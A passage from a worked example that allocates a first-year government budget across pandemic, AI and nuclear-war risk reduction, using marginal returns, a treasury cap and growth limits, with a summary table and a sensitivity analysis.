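4. **Find the marginal return.** Specialists guess that 1% more spending would prevent 0.2% of the expected harm from pandemics and AI, and 0.1% of the harm from nuclear war. For pandemics, 0.2% of $6 billion is $12 million. Spending is worth increasing until a further 1% costs $12 million, which happens at $1.2 billion. The same method gives $0.6 billion for AI and $0.2 billion for nuclear war.
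5. **Fit the available money.** The treasury offers $1.5 billion instead of the full $2 billion. Returns are logarithmic, so the officials divide it in the ratio 6:3:1.
6. **Limit the growth.** No programme can more than double in a year without wasting money. That caps AI at $120 million, and the officials divide the other $1.38 billion between pandemics and nuclear war in the ratio 6:1.

| $ billion a year | Pandemics | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
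|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of removing the risk | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| After removing the overlap | 6.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Best budget by marginal return | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Share of the treasury's money | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| **First-year budget** | **1.18** | **0.12** | **0.20** | **1.50** |

The best budget, $2 billion, is 18% of the expected harm, below the 37% limit. AI gets much less than its share at first, although another dollar would prevent $5 of harm if the AI programme could use it. If AI spending keeps doubling, it will reach $450 million in the third year. Pandemic funding will then have to fall back to $900 million, so the health ministry should spend the temporary extra on equipment rather than on staff it would later have to dismiss.

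The specialists' guess about AI barely affects the first-year budget. If 1% more spending prevented only 0.05% of the harm, a quarter of what they assumed, the AI programme would still justify spending more than the $120 million it can use. The choice of anchor has a larger effect. If the officials had started from $2.5 million per death instead of $5 million, the first-year total would be $820 million. Spending on pandemics and nuclear war would not increase, but the AI programme would still double.
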